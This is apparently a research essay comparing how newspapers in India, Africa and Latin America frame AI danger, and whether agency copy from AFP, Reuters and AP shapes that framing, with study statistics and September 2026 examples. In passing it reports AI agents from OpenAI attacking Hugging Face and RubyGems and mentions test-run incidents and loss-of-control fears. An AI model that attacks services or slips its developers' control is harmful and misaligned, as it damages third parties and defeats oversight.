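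The Estado de Minas case shows that domestication doesn't always happen, and the brake pedal in Le Matin shows that editors don't always print what they receive. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to choose the newspapers before looking at what they published, and record the ones that ran no story.

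## Whether imported copy changes how AI danger is framed

In September 2026 AFP sent its English and French clients different stories about the same blog post, so an agency can decide how a report frames the danger before any local editor reads it. Researchers need large samples to find out whether this shapes a whole country's coverage. If local outlets keep the agencies' framing, AI coverage in Delhi or Lagos should be about as gloomy as coverage in New York or London and rank the same dangers in the same order.

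Researchers have found that the order of dangers in AI coverage is quite similar around the world, but the tone varies. Nearly all their results describe AI coverage in general, though, and very few of the articles they counted were about catastrophe.

### Tone

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison of tone. It covers 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The Times of India, the Hindustan Times and The Hindu supplied 3,167 of them. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each article was positive, neutral or negative, and reduced its moral (the lesson a reader would take from it) to a few keywords. The study used eight versions of each prompt because models can answer differently when a question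 is reworded.

The researchers estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other three regions. Their published coefficients imply that an Indian article had about a 14% chance of being negative. They also imply that it had a 58% chance of being positive, compared with 25% for a North American article.

North American articles were also more likely to have a cautionary moral, with a keyword such as "risk", "safety" or "privacy". The gap was 15.1 percentage points, but it fell to 5.0 once the researchers adjusted for sentiment, so about two-thirds of it was associated with a gloomier tone. The odds of a cautionary moral in India were about half those in North America before the adjustment and about four-fifths afterwards, while the Middle East became practically indistinguishable from North America.

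Piper and Pearman attribute much of this to a general North American taste for bad news. In their comparison group of 4,000 articles that weren't mainly about AI, the chance of a negative article in North America was even higher, at 40.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all the comparison articles came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and the printed prompt is about how the story represents AI. If the models received that prompt for both groups, the comparison doesn't cleanly separate negativity about AI from negativity in general.

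Other researchers have found a similar divide. In a 2025 study in the journal *Telematics and Informatics*, Ittefaq and colleagues compared 38,787 articles from 12 countries. Piper and Pearman cite the study as also finding North American news relatively negative. Bárbara María Farías Mota analysed 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in 12 large newspapers, six in the Global North and six in the South. The two groups told fundamentally different stories about AI, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Weapon, wonder or both?* (2026).

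*Power, Emotion and AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, covers the same number of articles and newspapers over the same years, so it is almost certainly the same study and shouldn't be counted twice. According to its abstract, 41.7% of headlines in "central economies" were negative, while 51.5% of coverage in "peripheral" ones was positive. Without the positive share for the first group or the negative share for the second, these figures don't show how large the gap is. The articles are also about AI and politics, where surveillance and election interference come up more often than they would in AI news generally.

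### What a cheerful tone can't rule out

The Indian figures limit how much negative coverage these newspapers could have imported. Suppose agency copy was as negative as North American newspapers, at 33.1%. If it made up half of the Indian articles, at least 16.6% of the total would be negative, even if Indian journalists never wrote a negative article. The observed figure was only 14%. On this assumption, agency copy could be at most about 43% of the total. A share of a quarter would fit easily if about 8% of the remaining articles were negative.

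So the three Indian newspapers can't have imported most of their AI coverage with a North American tone intact. But agency copy doesn't necessarily have that tone, because agencies edit out opinion. An AFP report may well be more neutral than a Washington Post article about the same company. If so, an Indian newspaper could print only agency copy and its coverage could still be more cheerful than that of The New York Times. A proper test would include the tone of the agencies' own reports, which none of these comparisons measured.

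Imported copy can also carry optimism about AI. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies were generally cautious about AI but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. A newspaper without a technology reporter is more likely to rely on the vendor's account. In the African sample, for example, Research Snipers and press releases together supplied about a fifth of the articles. In a summary published by Daily Maverick (2025), Nkoala and colleagues listed AI's potential for farming, health care and economic growth as one of three main themes, alongside fears about the technology and more balanced explanations of it.

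Chile's press may also have imported some enthusiasm for AI. Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025), in *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*, analysed nearly 7,000 articles from four newspapers between 2008 and 2023. American technology companies were highly visible in the coverage, and critical issues came up rarely, though more often in recent years. The sample leans heavily on the conservative El Mercurio, the only one of the four in the database before December 2019.

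The optimism may equally have local origins. Valderrama Barragán and colleagues describe earlier research on "developmental journalism", in which newspapers focus on policies that promise national growth. They expected Chilean coverage to mix foreign and local elements, and argued against seeing it as simply imported from the North.

*Power, Emotion and AI* interprets cheerful coverage, roughly, as the hope of countries that depend on foreign technology, so such coverage doesn't refute the dependence view either.

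Tone is also a poor measure of framing. "AI could kill everyone, so companies should slow down" and "AI could kill everyone, so governments should take over the laboratories" are equally negative but propose very different remedies. If an editor printed the first sentence in an otherwise enthusiastic article about a new model, a program that scored the whole article might rate it positive.

### How much space existential risk gets

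*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which dangers newspapers wrote about in 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found harms in 16,312 of the articles and sorted the harms into categories. The existential category covered human extinction, loss of control that leads to war, and AI systems whose aims conflict with human interests.

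Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported harms, which put it fifth of six categories:

- Societal risks, such as lost jobs and deception: 50.6%
- Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination: 32.9%
- Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI: 14.2%
- Content safety risks, such as sexual images and hate speech: 8.3%
- Existential risks: 7.2%
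- Environmental risks: 1.9%

The researchers started with 12 categories but dropped six, including concentration of power, because GPT-4o didn't identify them reliably enough. Existential risk might have ranked lower among all 12.

The 7.24% is probably too high as well. When the researchers checked GPT-4o against 1,060 harms they had labelled by hand, it found 95% of the existential ones, but a quarter of the harms it classified as existential belonged in other categories. A rough correction for both errors lowers the share to about 5.7%. The printed prompt also defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because somebody pasted in the definition of another category. GPT-4o seems to have inferred the category's meaning from its name.

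Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in all six regions. Existential risk's share was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. The low African share counts against the idea that imported extinction stories are crowding local problems out of African newspapers, although only 1,693 of the 42,853 articles were African. India supplied almost half of the Asian articles, but the researchers didn't report its share separately, and the data doesn't cover Latin America.

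The similar ranking gives some support to the dependence view. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos suggest that the technology industry's influence and journalists' shared sense of what is newsworthy may have made coverage more alike. Agency copy could have the same effect, but so could the technology itself, since ChatGPT and deepfakes reached most of these countries at about the same time.

Coverage could differ more between outlets than between regions. Of the articles reporting harms in Oceania's right-leaning outlets, 23.1% mentioned existential risk, more than twice the share in any region as a whole. The figure is rough because there were few such outlets, but it fits the local-control view that an editor's politics can matter more than geography.

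### India and South Africa

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, gives separate figures for India and South Africa but uses a broader category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The category covers systems that pursue their own goals or have dangerous capabilities, but also unreliable software and decisions that nobody can explain. A story about a driverless car that fails in heavy rain would count, so these figures don't measure how much attention extinction received.

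| Country | Articles reporting harms | Share with safety, failures and limitations | Rank among seven categories | Harms per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 20.1% | 4th | 3.0 |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 18.9% | 4th | 3.1 |
| India | 1,255 | 14.8% | 6th | 2.6 |
| Australia | 561 | 14.4% | 6th | 3.1 |
| Israel | 266 | 21.4% | 4th | 2.6 |
| South Africa | 206 | 18.4% | 5th | 3.1 |

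India's share is clearly lower than America's, but Australia's is lower still, so the table doesn't show a simple divide between North and South. Indian articles also mentioned fewer harms of any kind, which probably explains part of the difference. South Africa's figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so its true share could match India's or exceed America's. Daily Maverick alone supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles.

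The two studies by these researchers used the same news database over the same period and many of the same methods, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The country labels are also imperfect, since the American group in the six-country study includes 123 articles from Singapore's Channel NewsAsia.

### Coverage in Spanish and Portuguese

Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, came closer to comparing how newspapers frame catastrophe. They analysed 836 English-language articles from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States and 826 Spanish-language articles from Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain. They used a program to group words that tended to occur together into 20 topics for each language, then read representative articles and combined the topics into six broad narratives.

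One of these narratives set AI against humans, through comparisons of their intelligence or warnings of human extinction. It was about equally prominent in English and Spanish. Stories about corporate investment were much more common in English, and rivalry between the United States and China was a distinct topic only in English. The Spanish-language newspapers wrote more about education, jobs and European regulation.

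This pattern fits selective importing better than wholesale importing. Latin American editors may have taken the extinction warnings and left out the geopolitics, perhaps because an arms race between two other countries seemed less useful to their readers than news about jobs. But the extinction narrative includes many articles that are only about whether a computer can think like a person, so its equal prominence doesn't prove that warnings of catastrophe were equally common. In addition, two of the nine Spanish-language outlets are in Spain, and the results don't separate them from the Latin American ones.

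The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examines AI coverage in Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo, The New York Times and the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant from June 2020 to September 2023. It found that all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The nuclear comparison could have reached Folha through an agency report, but also through a translated column or a Brazilian journalist who had read the May 2023 statement, which itself compares AI with nuclear war.

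### Why averages miss imported warnings

Even if foreign agencies supplied most stories about extinction, these averages would barely change. Suppose catastrophic risk made up 5% of a country's AI coverage and 80% of those stories were agency copy. Imported warnings would then make up 4% of the country's AI articles. If all of them were negative, rather than 14% of them, the country's negative share would rise by about 3.4 percentage points, which is much less than the gap of about 19 points between India and North America.

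The share of imported warnings may be even smaller. The 7.24% in the 27-country study is a share of the articles that reported harms, which comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all 42,853. If agencies wrote 80% of those, imported warnings would make up 2.2% of AI coverage. A newspaper could therefore take nearly all its articles on human extinction from AFP while its AI coverage as a whole looked almost entirely local.

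Researchers would have to separate agency copy from the rest to see this, and none of the datasets below does so.

| Study | Articles | Latest articles | Treatment of reprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman | 12,924, including the comparison group | September 2024 | No step described |
| Mota | 6,829 | 2024 | The published summaries mention no step |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 42,853 | October 2024 | Keeps only national news sites; no step for agency copy |
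| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 31,252 | October 2024 | Removes press-release sites, but not agency copy or press releases inside newspapers |
| Paganoni and Becerra | 1,662 | July 2024 | Removes duplicates |

An older dataset shows why removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 24,827 English-language articles published up to November 2023 and removed duplicates by title, content and publisher. If two newspapers printed the same Reuters report, both copies may have stayed because the publishers differed. The dataset also counts the Indian agency IANS as an outlet, with 471 articles, so an IANS report could appear once under the agency and again under a newspaper that printed it. PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute company announcements, supplied another 3,076 articles, or 12% of the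 total.

Whether to remove reprints depends on what a researcher wants to know. If ten Nigerian sites publish one AFP report, counting it ten times better reflects what their readers saw. Counting it once is better for measuring how many different stories there were, but makes the coverage look less dependent on AFP than it was. The best solution is to keep all ten and label them as agency copy.

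The samples in the two studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos may also overrepresent agency copy. Both were limited to free pages, which made up 26% of the suitable articles in the 27-country study. Newspapers have more reason to charge for their own investigations than for an AFP report that readers can find free elsewhere.

None of the datasets in the table goes beyond October 2024. They cover the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023 but not the test incidents and calls for a slowdown of 2026, when catastrophic risk probably made up a larger share of AI news. *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, published by Middle East AI News, reports that the media-monitoring firm Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 37 markets in 2025 and classed 57% as positive. That analysis also predates the events of 2026.

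### What agency reports of catastrophe emphasise

There seems to be no published count of what agencies stress when they report on catastrophic AI risk, but the first reports on Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown give some idea. The headlines from AFP, Reuters, AP and Europa Press all mentioned the head of Anthropic and the same remedy, that companies should develop AI more slowly. In that framing, the companies cause the danger by moving too fast and are also responsible for preventing it.

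A newspaper that prints only an imported report on AI danger tells its readers little about what their own government could do. Eastleigh Voice gave people in Nairobi that local context in June when it said Kenya had no framework for AI safety, which left them to decide whether the country should create one.

Paganoni and Becerra make a related criticism. They argue that technology leaders dominate the extinction narrative, that it reduces ethical questions to control and regulation, and that it draws attention away from existing military uses of AI. They also suggest that the 2023 pause letter reflected an industry push for self-regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the letter, which asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly.

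None of the four September headlines mentioned China, though the full reports may have. The rivalry between the US and China is a common subject in English-language coverage of AI, and it made up 11.41% of the coverage of AI and politics in *Power, Emotion and AI*. It is also one of the main objections to slowing down, because an American company that pauses may lose ground to a Chinese one. Readers may think the companies could stop whenever they liked if an agency's warnings never mention this objection, or conclude that no company can stop if every report does.

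### Comparing stories about the same event

A better test would compare agency and staff stories about the same event in the same newspapers. If the events differ, the framing may differ only because the agency covered an extinction warning while the local reporter covered a product launch. Comparing stories within each newspaper also removes the effect of its usual tone.

*Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (2026) uses 308 articles to compare how 19 newspapers in 19 countries covered deepfakes in the war between Russia and Ukraine. It records whom each newspaper held responsible, what it considered the threat to be and which solutions it proposed. These categories suit AI warnings much better than a score for positive or negative tone. Testing whether imported copy changes the framing would also require comparing agency copy with staff stories within each newspaper.

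To compare agency and staff stories about AI warnings, a researcher could choose ten events, such as the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the disclosures of 2026, and collect coverage from a dozen newspapers. People who didn't know who had written each story would record the danger it described, its cause, the proposed remedy, and whether anyone disagreed. If, for example, 30% of one group and 15% of the other called for action by the reader's own government, a sample of about 120 agency stories and 120 staff stories would give the researcher roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

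Many staff stories will draw on agency copy, as the Hindustan Times report on Amodei probably drew on AFP. The researcher would need to use text reuse detection to group these rewritten stories separately, since they show what local editors change. It would also help to collect the agency reports that each newspaper received but didn't print. If an editor in Lagos runs AFP's alarming stories and ignores its sceptical ones, the printed stories will make AFP look more alarming than it is.

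If a newspaper's agency stories blamed different people or proposed different remedies from its staff stories, the imported copy would very probably be changing how the paper framed AI danger. If they were alike, comparing them with staff stories written before the first agency report arrived would help show whether local journalists had taken their framing from it.

It would take less work to start with the data that Piper and Pearman have released, which include their judgements of the 3,167 Indian articles. A researcher could look up the bylines, separate the stories credited to Reuters, AFP, AP or PTI from those by staff, and compare their tone and morals within each newspaper. Few of the articles would be about catastrophe, but the comparison would at least show whether agency stories about AI in Indian newspapers are gloomier than staff articles.

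## Who is quoted and whose columns are reprinted

Much of a story's framing depends on whom the reporter quotes. Someone who runs an AI laboratory will probably describe the danger differently from someone who regulates one. A person in a country without large laboratories may care most about who gets to decide. A newspaper that prints agency copy also accepts the agency's choice of whom to quote.

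After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, AFP published a background report that quoted nobody from India, Africa or Latin America. Over the next few weeks, journalists in those regions wrote their own articles. Some quoted local people, while others relied on the same American executives as the agencies.

### Names in Brazilian coverage, 2023 to 2024

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, examined which people and companies appeared in Brazilian AI coverage between July 2023 and February 2024. They started with 7,514 texts mentioning artificial intelligence from 13 popular news outlets. Many mentioned it only in passing, so they scored each text using TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high when a term is frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection. They removed texts that scored below the median, unless AI was in the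 headline, and analysed the remaining 3,560.

A program then picked out the names of people, organisations and places. Of the 20 most common names, 15 belonged to big technology companies, their products or their bosses, and these made up about 77% of the mentions in the top 20. ChatGPT came first with 2,922 mentions, ahead of OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman (1,070) and Elon Musk (798) were the only individuals. The only Brazilian names were Brazil and the Superior Electoral Court, which together made up about 10% of the mentions.

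These figures count mentions, not quotations. A review of a new phone can name Samsung ten times without quoting anybody. A top-20 list also omits people who each appear only once or twice. If 1,000 of the articles each quoted a different Brazilian researcher and named that person twice, Brazilian researchers would have 2,000 mentions, almost twice as many as Altman, but none would come near the top 20. Hernandes and Corsi conclude that industry sources dominated the coverage, which is plausible, but somebody would have to read the articles and count the quotations to confirm it.

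Warnings of catastrophe hardly appear in the study's results. The researchers sorted the articles into 19 topics with a word-grouping program similar to Paganoni and Becerra's, then read the ten most typical articles in each. The largest topic, AI at work, had 1,089 articles, and none of the topics was about extinction or loss of control. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in the middle of the study period, but none of the four days with unusually heavy AI coverage fell in that month. One was the day Google launched its chatbot Bard in Brazil, when 19 of 53 articles covered the launch. Another followed a $277 billion rise in the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia.

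The other two days came in late February 2024, when the electoral court banned deepfakes from election campaigns and told candidates to disclose their use of AI. Brazilian reporters clearly write about Brazilian institutions when those institutions make decisions about AI. A blog post from San Francisco involves no such decision, so a reporter in Brasília has to find another reason to call someone.

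Foreign copy also appeared. "The New York Times" appeared 119 times, more than any other four-word phrase. Some of these mentions referred to the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, and others to articles that Brazilian outlets had licensed from it or summarised. The BBC World Service first published most of the articles that the researchers read on the misuse of AI-generated images.

The dependence view predicts that American executives will dominate even locally written stories, and the names in the Brazilian coverage fit that prediction. But Hernandes and Corsi also cite earlier research that found industry dominating AI news in Britain and Canada. So some of the pattern probably comes from how journalists everywhere cover technology companies, rather than from Brazil's place in the world.

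The African study by Nkoala and colleagues has even less direct evidence about quotation. In their summary on allAfrica, they reported that researchers wrote only 4% of the 724 articles, and that the most frequent words included "he" and "his" but no feminine pronouns. A journalist can quote a researcher who didn't write the article, and "he" may refer to Elon Musk or to a Kenyan minister. Still, if women had often been the main sources, "she" would probably have ranked higher.

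### Sources in the September reports

Four articles from September 2026 show how differently agencies and local journalists chose their sources. One is the AFP explainer that Deccan Chronicle and the Pakistani broadcaster Geo News both ran. In Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, two AP technology writers covered much the same ground two days later. The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth published a short text to introduce a video, Down To Earth's *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026). The Indian site Rediff carried a longer follow-up, Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*

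The table counts everyone whose views the text quotes or paraphrases, and groups them by where their organisation is based. It doesn't cover Down To Earth's video.

| Article | People | Country | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP explainer | 9 | United States 8, Britain 1 | 4 heads of AI companies, 1 former AI researcher, 1 entrepreneur, 2 politicians, 1 former presidential adviser |
| Huamani and Chan, AP | At least 8 | United States 5, Britain 1, Canada 1, not stated 1 | 5 heads of AI companies, 1 academic, 1 think-tank researcher, 1 former official who now teaches |
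| Down To Earth, India | 1 | United States 1 | 1 head of an AI company |
| Das, Rediff, India | At least 2 | India 1, United States 1 | 1 head of an AI company, 1 head of a cybersecurity company |

AFP included disagreement, as the access view predicts. Four of the nine people it quoted doubted either the case for a slowdown or Amodei's motives. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele thought Amodei was advertising Anthropic to investors shortly before it sold shares to the public. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, suspected that the companies feared lawsuits over cyberattacks. Trump dismissed the warnings, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, worried about losing to China.

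But all nine were arguing about what American companies and the American government should do, and they mentioned China only as a rival. None was an academic, and none came from a country that would be affected by the decision but have no part in making it.

The explainer also doesn't seem to rest on interviews. Roemmele's remark came from X and one of Amodei's from the American network CBS, and when AFP asked three AI companies about possible talks, none replied immediately. A reporter in Lagos could have found most of these quotations online, but AFP saved its clients the time needed to find and arrange them.

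AP quoted more people from outside the big laboratories. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" and suggested that governments could instead limit the companies' access to electricity and water. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warned that independent auditors would remain under the companies' control until the companies made their commitments solid and public.

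Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised the objection closest to what an Indian or Kenyan official might say. He complained that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would agree on the standards and the speed limit. Cohere competes with those labs, so Gomez had a commercial reason to object, but readers in New Delhi could have the same concern without any commercial interest.

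An editor's choice of agency therefore affected who was quoted as well as the headline. The nine people AFP quoted were all men, and none were researchers. AP quoted eight people, including three women and two researchers. Neither agency quoted anyone from its clients' own region.

### What local reporters added

Down To Earth ran a locally written article with no local sources. Its staff wrote a little over 100 words about the test incidents and mentioned only Amodei by name. They also asked their own question, whether AI is "out of control" or safety work has simply fallen behind. A count of bylines would classify the article as Indian, although its only source is an American executive.

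Das added comments from an Indian executive, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek. Desai thought the laboratories should "walk the talk" but didn't expect them to stop. One reason, already in the AFP explainer, was that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. Desai also made a less familiar argument, that companies used to need skilled people to improve a technology but now need only money for infrastructure. If that's right, a shortage of talent won't slow the companies down, and they have little reason to stop while investors keep paying for data centres.

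According to its summary, the Rediff report also included advice that many businesses should use cheaper, less capable models for now. An Indian company could act on that within a week, but the AFP explainer offers nothing it could act on so soon. Desai, however, is an expert on cyberattacks, not on whether people could lose control of an advanced system. Das therefore made the story more relevant to Indian businesses without adding an Indian specialist on its most alarming claim.

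CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) shifted the story to what a slowdown would mean for India, which isn't yet developing the most advanced models. Analysts saw wider adoption of AI and managing its consequences as the more immediate concern. CNA is a Singapore broadcaster, so its report shows that foreign coverage can be more relevant to India than a piece that an Indian magazine wrote itself.

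The most ambitious follow-up came from the Lagos technology site TechCabal. In *Could AI threaten humanity?*, Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans whether AI could eventually threaten humanity, perhaps even by killing everyone. The AFP explainer had no African sources. Adoyi also didn't assume that Africans would have opinions only about jobs, data or access.

Conducting eight interviews took much more work than running agency copy. The resulting article takes about 17 minutes to read, compared with four for the Rediff report. It appeared 12 days after Amodei's blog post, while the Rediff report appeared after ten days and CNA's after 19. AFP published its full story within hours. This timing fits the local-control prediction that journalists add local people once the first day's news is over.

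### Local specialists and columnists

Reporters can find specialists on catastrophic risk outside California. The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports African researchers who work on AI safety, and AI Safety South Africa does similar work in Cape Town. India has the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, a leading engineering university, although much of the centre's work concerns more ordinary harms. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales publishes research on global catastrophes in Spanish. None of these groups supplied a source for the four articles in the table.

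Reporters who write about AI only twice a year may not know these people exist. Hernandes and Corsi describe a related problem in Brazil, where newspapers have cut staff and specialist reporters are expensive. Complicated subjects therefore go to general reporters, who tend to write about them less critically.

Indian columnists were quicker to treat the danger as a concern for India. Two days after Amodei's post, the Delhi newspaper The Pioneer published Mithun MK's column *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026). Leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India, China and Brazil, had just met in New Delhi. Their declaration promised access to AI, safety and digital skills, but didn't propose any limits on the most advanced systems.

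Mithun MK was sceptical about predictions of extinction and thought no government should base its policy on one researcher's worst case. The columnist argued for a pause because of failures that had already happened, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the cases Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Mithun MK asked India to seek a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and governments would agree in advance which capabilities should trigger more testing or a halt. The columnist also warned that American and Chinese companies might use a pause to preserve their lead.

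In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), Ajay Kumar began with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, and took the prediction of extinction more seriously. "Ahimsa" is the principle of non-violence, and the column appeared the evening before Gandhi's birthday. Kumar described two risks, superintelligence itself and its concentration in the United States and China. He argued that everyone would bear the consequences, including the many countries that see little role for themselves because they have no frontier laboratories.

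Kumar's main proposal was for India to add thresholds based on what an AI system can do, rather like the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more autonomous a system became, the more evidence its developer would need before releasing it. The EU's AI Act mostly judges a system by how people use it, so a customer-service program counts as fairly low-risk. Kumar pointed out that such a program might later learn to find and correct a company's mistakes on its own, which would make it a different kind of system even though it was still doing customer service.

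India could keep a model out of its market but couldn't stop a company from training it in California. If people lost control of the model during training, Indian rules about deployment would come too late. Kumar would presumably answer that large markets influence developers elsewhere, as Europe's already does, and that India can press the United States and China for common rules. Both columnists rely on the rest of the world having more influence than it has shown so far.

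Other writers in the same weeks had different priorities. In Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), the economist Nitin Desai argued for a policy that would keep India from depending on others and let it retain some control over AI. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged India to use legislation to shape AI safety and set an example for other emerging economies. Adegoke (2026) reported in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* that the absence of African languages from large language models had become a major concern for policymakers and technology leaders in Africa.

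These priorities compete for a minister's time, but the arguments for them are compatible. A country that relied on two or three foreign models for its banks and hospitals would find it very hard to switch one off if it misbehaved, so reducing dependence could also be a safety measure. Kumar made nearly the same connection by treating concentration as a risk in itself. Local experts who talk about dependence or adoption therefore do not necessarily dismiss the risk of catastrophe.

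In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published by the Indian site Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) divided the public into people who think AI may kill everyone, people who think the executives are fooling everyone, and people who don't know. They proposed a fourth camp for people who believe that the executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill everyone anyway. These two beliefs are compatible because an executive's motive for giving a warning is little evidence of whether the warning is true.

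Samrat X and Sharma cited only foreign sources in their account of the debate: Coxon, Amodei, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knew how to make a sensible one. The argument is the writers' own, but a count of sources would show nothing Indian in the account, because such counts are better at measuring who supplies a story's facts and opinions than who does the thinking.

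### Reprinted analysis and columns

Foreign commentary also reached these regions under the original writers' names. On 15 September, the Namibian Sun published *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*, an analysis by the BBC's technology editor, Kleinman (2026). It begins with Kleinman's memory of attending the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where participants discussed the most serious threats imaginable.

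The page's metadata, the information a website gives to search engines, lists Kleinman as the author and the Namibian Sun as the copyright holder. A program that relied on those two fields would probably record the analysis as Namibian, and someone would have to recognise Kleinman's name to correct the error.

A Brazilian example is easier to trace. On 13 September Correio Braziliense, a newspaper in the capital, ran *Profissionais de IA estão 'genuinamente assustados' com futuro da humanidade* (Livesay, 2026). The headline quotes Coxon's description of AI professionals as "genuinely frightened" about humanity's future. The page's canonical link, a hidden tag that identifies the original version of a text for search engines, points to the BBC's Portuguese site. Researchers could collect these tags automatically from thousands of pages. The method would miss publishers that leave the tag out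 or, like the Namibian Sun, point it to themselves, but it would work on translations, which can't be matched to the original by comparing word sequences.

About 26 hours later the Brazilian business site InfoMoney published a New York Times report in Portuguese with nearly the opposite emphasis. Huang and Isaac (2026) reported in *Alguns no Vale do Silício estão questionando apelos por uma desaceleração* that some technology leaders objected to the calls for a slowdown and accused others of sensationalising AI's risks to hold back competitors. Foreign suppliers had now given Brazilians both the warnings and the suspicions about them, though a reader of only one of the two sites would have seen only one side. In both reports, the people arguing worked in the American technology industry.

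The Livesay and Huang and Isaac articles are news reports, and Kleinman's is an analysis by a reporter. They argue less openly than an opinion column from Project Syndicate or The New York Times, so their influence is harder to notice. Readers know that a columnist wants to persuade them, but when a reporter decides that the important question is whether Silicon Valley's executives are sincere, that choice looks like part of the news.

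Locally written articles can also rely on this circle of sources. Three days before Amodei's post, the Brazilian magazine Veja published *O medo que OpenAI e Anthropic discutem longe dos holofotes* (Machado da Costa, 2026). Its summary relies on a former researcher at the two companies, who described executives' fear of an uncontrolled superintelligence, and on an Anthropic leader who put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. On the Brazilian technology site Canaltech, Fischer (2026) asked in *O que realmente está por trás do medo das grandes empresas* what really lay behind the companies' fear, and pointed out that executives and researchers had discussed loss of control for years. Both sites filed these pieces under business, Veja in "Economia" and Canaltech in "Mercado" ("market").

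Reprinted articles can also criticise Western influence. The summary in which Nkoala and colleagues complained about Western voices ran on allAfrica and the South African site Daily Maverick. AllAfrica distributes about 600 reports a day from more than 90 news organisations and hundreds of other contributors, and it has no legal right to edit them. Three of the four scholars work at South African universities, so their argument reached readers in many other African countries from within the continent. Galtung expected little news to pass between Periphery countries in this way.

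Academics can write for a general audience without a fee because a university employs them, but a freelance journalist in Kampala can't easily do the same. If unpaid experts and well-funded foreign media supply most of the free commentary, African professors may become more visible while African reporters do not. The scholars' article was also about hype in general, so it doesn't show that African arguments about catastrophic risk circulate equally well.

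### Do imports displace local reporting or prompt it?

Foreign copy can displace local work by using up space, money or attention. Space matters most in print. If an opinion page has room for three columns and the editor runs one from New York, a local writer loses a place. A website has no such limit, but its editor still has limited time. An editor who already has a finished report on Amodei may decide the subject needs no more work and send the reporter to a budget speech.

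Hernandes and Corsi note that by April 2024 researchers had mapped 209 projects in Brazil that used facial recognition for policing and public security, yet the articles in their study largely overlooked surveillance and mentioned racism only 52 times. Imported warnings probably don't explain these omissions, because warnings hardly featured in the coverage, which gave far more space to news about products and companies.

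There is better evidence that agency coverage prompted the September articles. On 11 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software, two months before the Hugging Face incident. Three days later Mithun MK cited the report in an argument about Indian foreign policy. Kumar's column, Adoyi's interviews and the Rediff report also followed events that the agencies had covered heavily.

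But the events may have prompted these articles without any help from the agencies. Samrat X and Sharma linked directly to posts on X by Coxon, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, which anyone in Delhi could read as soon as AFP could. The agencies may still have made the subject seem important to editors, but the order of publication can't prove that they did.

Imported articles could also lead newspapers to publish more local opinion and less local reporting. A column reacting to a big warning from California takes a few hours to write, whereas an investigation of facial recognition in Recife might take months. A researcher who counted both as "local content" would see an increase and miss the decline in reporting.

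Counting agency stories and staff stories week by week wouldn't show which of these explanations is right either. A dramatic event increases both, so the two counts would rise together even if each agency story discouraged an editor from assigning a local one. Researchers need cases where the supply of agency copy changes for some newspapers but not others.

Suppose ten newspapers lose their AFP service and ten similar ones keep it. Before the change, both groups average ten staff-written AI articles per newspaper a month. Afterwards, the newspapers without AFP average 13 and the others 11. Losing AFP is therefore associated with two extra articles per newspaper a month, which suggests that agency copy had been displacing local work. If the newspapers without AFP had instead dropped to eight while the others rose to 11, that would suggest agency copy had been prompting local work.

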